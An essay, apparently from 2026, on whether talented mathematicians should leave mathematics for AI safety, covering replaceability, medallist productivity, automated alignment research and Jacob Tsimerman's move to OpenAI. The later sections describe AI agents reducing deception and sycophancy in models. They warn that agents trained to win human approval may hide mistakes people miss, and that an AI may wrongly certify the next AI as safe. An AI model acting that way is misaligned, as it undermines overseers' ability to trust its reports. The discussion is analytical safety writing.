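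It is much clearer that the models depend on the work of mathematicians in general. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite technique that replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. The technique appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers very far apart, as did a paper he wrote with Sabine Braun and another paper that extended theirs. Henry Wilton complains in the same collection that the models learned to reason from work that mathematicians had made freely available. Konstantin Kakaes, writing for *Quanta Magazine*, points to the long research programme that made the AI solution of the Navier–Stokes problem possible.

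So AI is not an independent rival to mathematicians the way Gray was to Bell. If mathematicians had stopped work in 1990, the models of 2026 would have had much less to learn from. But that doesn't show that any one famous proof was necessary. Sauer's example suggests that a versatile technique may have helped the models more than a solution to a famous problem would have.

The models also needed people to ask the questions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026) contrasts a "checklist model", on which mathematics advances when someone solves a recognised problem, with a view of progress as open-ended. AI's results in 2026 are mostly evidence about solving recognised problems. They show that a machine could prove what Sogge conjectured, but not how soon somebody else would have thought of the conjecture.

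### If everyone took the advice

A result comes anyway only if somebody keeps working on it. If every mathematician left for a more urgent problem, expecting others to prove the theorems, nobody would be left to prove them. Bostrom's completion conjecture likewise assumes that research continues.

He answers that the advice applies only at the margin, and a simple model supports this. Suppose that 1,000 equally able mathematicians would need ten years on average to prove a theorem, and that halving their number would double the wait. If one of them leaves, the proof comes less than four days later. If ten leave, it comes about five weeks later. But if only 100 were left, the wait would be 100 years, and one more departure would add another year. Each departure delays the proof by more than the one before, so people who follow the reasoning would stop leaving long before the field was empty.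 Similarly, it would be disastrous if everyone took advice to become a doctor, but some people should still study medicine.

The model assumes that all mathematicians are equally able, but Bostrom's argument concerns "some of the best minds". Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 account for half the chance of finding the proof in any given year. If those ten leave, the wait doubles to 20 years, even though 99% of the field remains. This creates a tension between premises 2 and 3, because a more exceptional mathematician might achieve more elsewhere, but it is less likely that someone else would soon have proved their theorems.

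The field may also shrink for other reasons. Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, fears that young people will lose the incentive to train, much as in Gowers's thought experiment. If many of them stay away, each further departure will delay discoveries more, at least on the problems that still need people.

When AI can solve a problem, it matters less if mathematicians leave the field. If AI will prove a theorem in 2030, the proof will arrive by then however many mathematicians leave. But this also depends on AI developers continuing their work. If governments or companies slow them down, the AI proof comes later, and a human proof brings the result forward by more. So anyone who wants to delay more powerful AI to leave more time for safety research should also expect the delay to make mathematicians' discoveries more valuable.

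## Whether talented researchers should change fields

If a mathematician expects a rival or an AI to prove the next theorem soon, they have a reason to stop, but they still need something better to do. Premise 3 is that such people could do more good elsewhere, and premise 4 is that they should move to problems that have a deadline. But someone else might do that work too, so both premises face the difficulty that premise 2 raised for mathematics.

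### The surgeon's hundred operations

Career advisers in effective altruism used this kind of reasoning before Bostrom's version appeared. In February and March 2012, more than two years before *Superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours published two blog posts on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not.

The organisation's usual example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Had the surgeon chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired somebody else. If the replacement would have saved 95 of the same patients, the surgeon's counterfactual impact is five lives rather than 100. Bostrom treats a discovery the same way, except that he subtracts what a later discoverer would have done.

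Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, retreated from the idea in its July 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the surgeon saves fewer than 100 lives, but denied that anyone knows how many fewer. If the true figure is half, that is still 50 lives. An employer who loses the best candidate may find nobody else suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. A second candidate, if there is one, may be much worse at the job. If the first candidate accepts, the second is free to do something useful elsewhere.

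Todd also apologised for 80,000 Hours' early messaging, which had sometimes suggested that a job's direct impact was typically close to zero and had used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. He worried that this had put some people off working at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. He now advised people either to investigate the particular job, for instance by asking the employer what would happen if they turned it down, or to focus on other factors, such as how well the job suited them.

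Todd's corrections matter more in some fields than in others. Many people compete for each permanent job in pure mathematics, so a university that loses a good candidate will rarely leave the post empty. In a small field that struggles to hire, the post is more likely to stay empty. But Bostrom was writing about exceptional people, who may be much better than the next candidate in either kind of field.

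80,000 Hours now gives little space to replaceability. In November 2026, its archive had more than 1,000 items on career strategy, of which nine were about replaceability, the newest from 2020. It had 91 items on technical AI safety research, which is also one of the nine AI-focused career paths it lists. Loss of control over AI is first on its list of core problems. So the organisation steers people towards the kind of work Bostrom wanted without needing his argument.

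Few people seem to cite the Fields Medal passage itself. Todd does not mention it in his 2015 article, and most of the discussion took place on forums such as LessWrong. In Grace's reading group, one participant asked whether potential medallists should move into AI safety, and another asked why actual medallists shouldn't.

### Where the other person goes

In her note on replaceability, Grace argues that when the later discoverer moves to other work, somebody else might otherwise have done that work. That person then moves to other work too, and so on.

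Suppose ten mathematicians each solve one problem a year, all working down the same list from the most important problem to the least. They finish the 90th problem at the end of year 9. If one of them leaves, the other nine finish it a year later, but they finish the ninth problem only about five weeks late. After ten years, the smaller group has solved 90 problems instead of 100, and the ten it hasn't reached are the least important.

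In the example of the theorem proved in 2030 instead of 2034, the mathematician also freed up to four years of a rival's time for other problems. How much this supports staying in mathematics depends on how important those other problems are. If the 95th problem on the list is nearly as important as the fifth, the field loses valuable solutions when one person leaves, but it loses little if importance falls off quickly.

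The same model applies to safety research, but a deadline changes the result. If the deadline falls at the end of year 9, ten researchers will have solved 90 problems by then and nine will have solved 81. With nine researchers, the remaining nine solutions would come too late to help. If the deadline comes much later, or the nine problems turn out not to matter, the extra researcher achieves little.

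### Whether mathematical talent transfers

A LessWrong commenter objected in 2014 that Bostrom treats high-impact philosophy and high-impact mathematics as interchangeable, when someone brilliant at number theory may be ordinary at everything else.

The best evidence comes from *Prizes and Productivity*, in which the economists Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 "contenders", mathematicians who had won one of six other major prizes and whose early work was heavily cited. Borjas and Doran argue that the comparison is fair because luck partly decides who gets the medal. Oded Schramm, for example, missed the age limit for the 2002 medals by about three weeks.

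Medallists and contenders both published three or four papers a year until the year of the award. Afterwards the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders', and the medallists' papers became less likely to be among the most cited.

Borjas and Doran then looked at what the medallists were working on. They used a classification of mathematics and related subjects into 73 fields, and counted a paper as unfamiliar if it fell outside the author's two main fields and the 15 fields closest to each. Before the award, about 5% of papers in both groups were unfamiliar. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. An unfamiliar paper took about 0.2 years longer to write, and the medal led to about 0.6 more of them a year. The extra time comes to 0.12 years of work annually, which accounts for about half of the fall in output.

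These numbers are fairly encouraging for premise 3, since medallists do change subjects and the delay is a couple of months per paper. But the medallists chose their new subjects, many of which were still within mathematics. A count of papers also doesn't show whether the new work was worth more than the old. Borjas and Doran point to three medallists who brought mathematics to distant subjects, including Stephen Smale, who helped build the foundations of chaos theory, and David Mumford, who worked on vision. These examples show that such a move can work, but they don't show that it usually does, because the three are well known because they succeeded.

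Smale's case also suggests a defence of the years spent earning the medal. When he took up oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, a young physicist thought it absurd for a great mathematician to study something so elementary. Borjas and Doran think Smale's earlier achievements protected him from any real loss of prestige. A younger mathematician without a famous theorem might not have dared to make the change, or might not have found anyone to fund it. If so, solving a famous problem that could have waited may sometimes allow a person to work on a more urgent one later.

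### When AI does the safety research

Safety research may be replaceable too, since AI agents already do some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its scores on several tests and tried again. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

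For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers cost $150 an hour, and each agent about $4.

The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only the agents could test and revise their methods. Their result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. But a second comparison should worry anyone planning to move into this kind of work. In 30 further runs, the agents started from a human idea they were free to change, and they did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

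Premise 4 might seem to answer this, because a problem with a deadline can't wait for later researchers. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made a version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Only people working now can work on a risk that arrives early, while many more will be able to work on one that arrives late. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work. If a problem will get 1,000 researcher-years before the deadline, one more is worth ten times as much as it would be if the total were 10,000.

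He used this to compare two scenarios, one where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one where it takes 20 to 70 years. His colleagues' median estimates made the early scenario only 0.22 times as likely. But they also thought present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would attract ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. In a second model, where work now attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable.

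The factor of ten is the weak point today. A short time before the deadline used to mean little work would get done, but thousands of AI agents can do a lot of work quickly. If agents add the equivalent of 9,000 researcher-years to the 1,000 done by people, one person's extra year loses nine-tenths of its value. The deadline means that people who come later can't replace that person, but existing machines still can.

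This holds only if the agents' work can replace human work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that it can where it matters most. The agents in the August experiment had scores to improve, but nobody can safely measure how a very powerful system would behave when it could do serious harm. Researchers have to infer this from indirect evidence, and then combine many results that may share the same flaw. People often judge such questions badly. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss.

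It makes sense to leave old problems in mathematics to more capable successors, but not the control problem. Very little happens if an AI gives a wrong proof of a theorem, and in most sciences somebody eventually finds the mistake. With the control problem, Bowkis and colleagues warn, a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone does. People may not get another chance if an AI wrongly concludes that the next AI is safe.

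There is probably still important safety work for people to do, but it is less clear that mathematicians should do it. Mathematical proof is one of the paper's examples of a task with clear standards of success. Mathematicians spend their careers on problems of that kind, which are also the ones AI is taking over. Their habit of checking assumptions carefully should help, but the hardest judgements in safety research may depend more on experience with real AI systems.

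### Help that brings the deadline closer

Bostrom warned that some technical work on AI could speed up the development of dangerous systems more than it helps to control them. Suppose a researcher's work brings a solution to the control problem two years sooner, but also makes AI more useful and so brings superintelligence one year sooner. The net gain is one year. If the numbers are reversed, the researcher has made things worse, even if all their papers were about safety.

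Automated safety research carries this risk. The agents in the August experiment tried to raise scores on whatever tests the team gave them. The team chose safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's other abilities, but another team could use a similar system to improve those abilities. Companies may also find it easier to sell a model that deceives its users less.

A safety researcher might reply that AI companies would make the same progress anyway. This is the replaceability argument again, and Todd warned against using it this way. He wrote for 80,000 Hours that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it. Even if only the consequences count, a large harm may still be large after it is halved to account for replaceability. A researcher who expects others to do the harmful part of the work anyway should also ask whether those others would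 have done the helpful part.

### Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI

On 23 July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal, mainly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which connects number theory and geometry. At a press conference that day, he announced that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* describes this as leaving mathematics. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he is taking leave from the university and wants to use mathematical methods to study AI.

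Tsimerman seems to fit Bostrom's suspicion about famously hard problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems before anyone else. For his last two years of eligibility, he let himself become obsessed with winning the medal, giving up side projects he enjoyed and choosing work he thought would impress other mathematicians.

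He then concluded that the competition was nearly over. He told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he had stopped taking graduate students because he was unsure they would have careers. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese report, traces a similar forecast to an interview in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. AI proved famous conjectures in the following months, which suggests that his estimate of two years was, if anything, too long. If he was right, any theorem he proved after July would have come at most two years earlier than it otherwise would have.

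His other reason is the danger from AI. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper that classifies ways AI might kill all or nearly all people. Rieger (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* that he regards AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks an AI lab is the best place to work on it. In Ultracold's *World’s best mathematicians discuss AI with me*, a science journalist recalls him saying that he had not yet found the same joy in AI research as in mathematics, but felt compelled by the size of the risks. None of these reports traces his decision to Bostrom.

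Tsimerman thinks mathematicians can help explain how groups of AI agents behave and prove that they will not act in unintended ways. This is a good answer to the worry that talent may not transfer, since he would still be proving things. But by his own forecast, AI will soon be better at that too. People would then be left to decide what is worth proving and whether the mathematical description matches the real system, since a proof that agents never break a rule is little use if the rule is wrong.

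Many mathematicians were angry. Some told Scientific American that the move was a betrayal, that he was naive to think he could change OpenAI from within, or even that he should not have received the medal. "What a dick move," an anonymous professor told Coda Story. Geordie Williamson, who has written papers with AI companies, was mostly sad. Others were pleased, including Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who publicly welcomed him.

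Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. The comparison makes premise 3 an objection to the move, because it implies that Tsimerman's talent is worth more in mathematics. The objection would be strong if Tsimerman were still as valuable to mathematics as Messi was to football. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal on the same day, thinks this is the case. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he predicts that people will supply new theories while AI fills in technical details, which, if right, would mean that Tsimerman gave up more than he thinks.

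Michael Harris of Columbia University, a long-standing critic of the mechanisation of mathematics, complained that a medallist who predicts the end of human mathematicians will discourage young people from entering the field. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's advice too. He offered it to a few people at the margin, but a medallist at a press conference speaks to every student who is listening. Tsimerman replied to his critics that people should not withhold the truth because it is frightening. That is fair if the forecast is right, and some students may be grateful to have heard it early.

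It is too soon to know whether OpenAI will use his work to make its systems safer or to release them sooner. But days after his announcement, he welcomed an open letter from employees of AI companies calling for ways to pause or slow AI development.

Tsimerman's largest effect may come through other people. He told Understanding AI that he was using his new publicity to direct as many people as he could into AI safety. He would have had much less publicity if he had left mathematics at 25. But Cotton-Barratt cautioned that recruiting people into the field could take decades to produce results, and Tsimerman expects AI to overtake mathematicians in two years.
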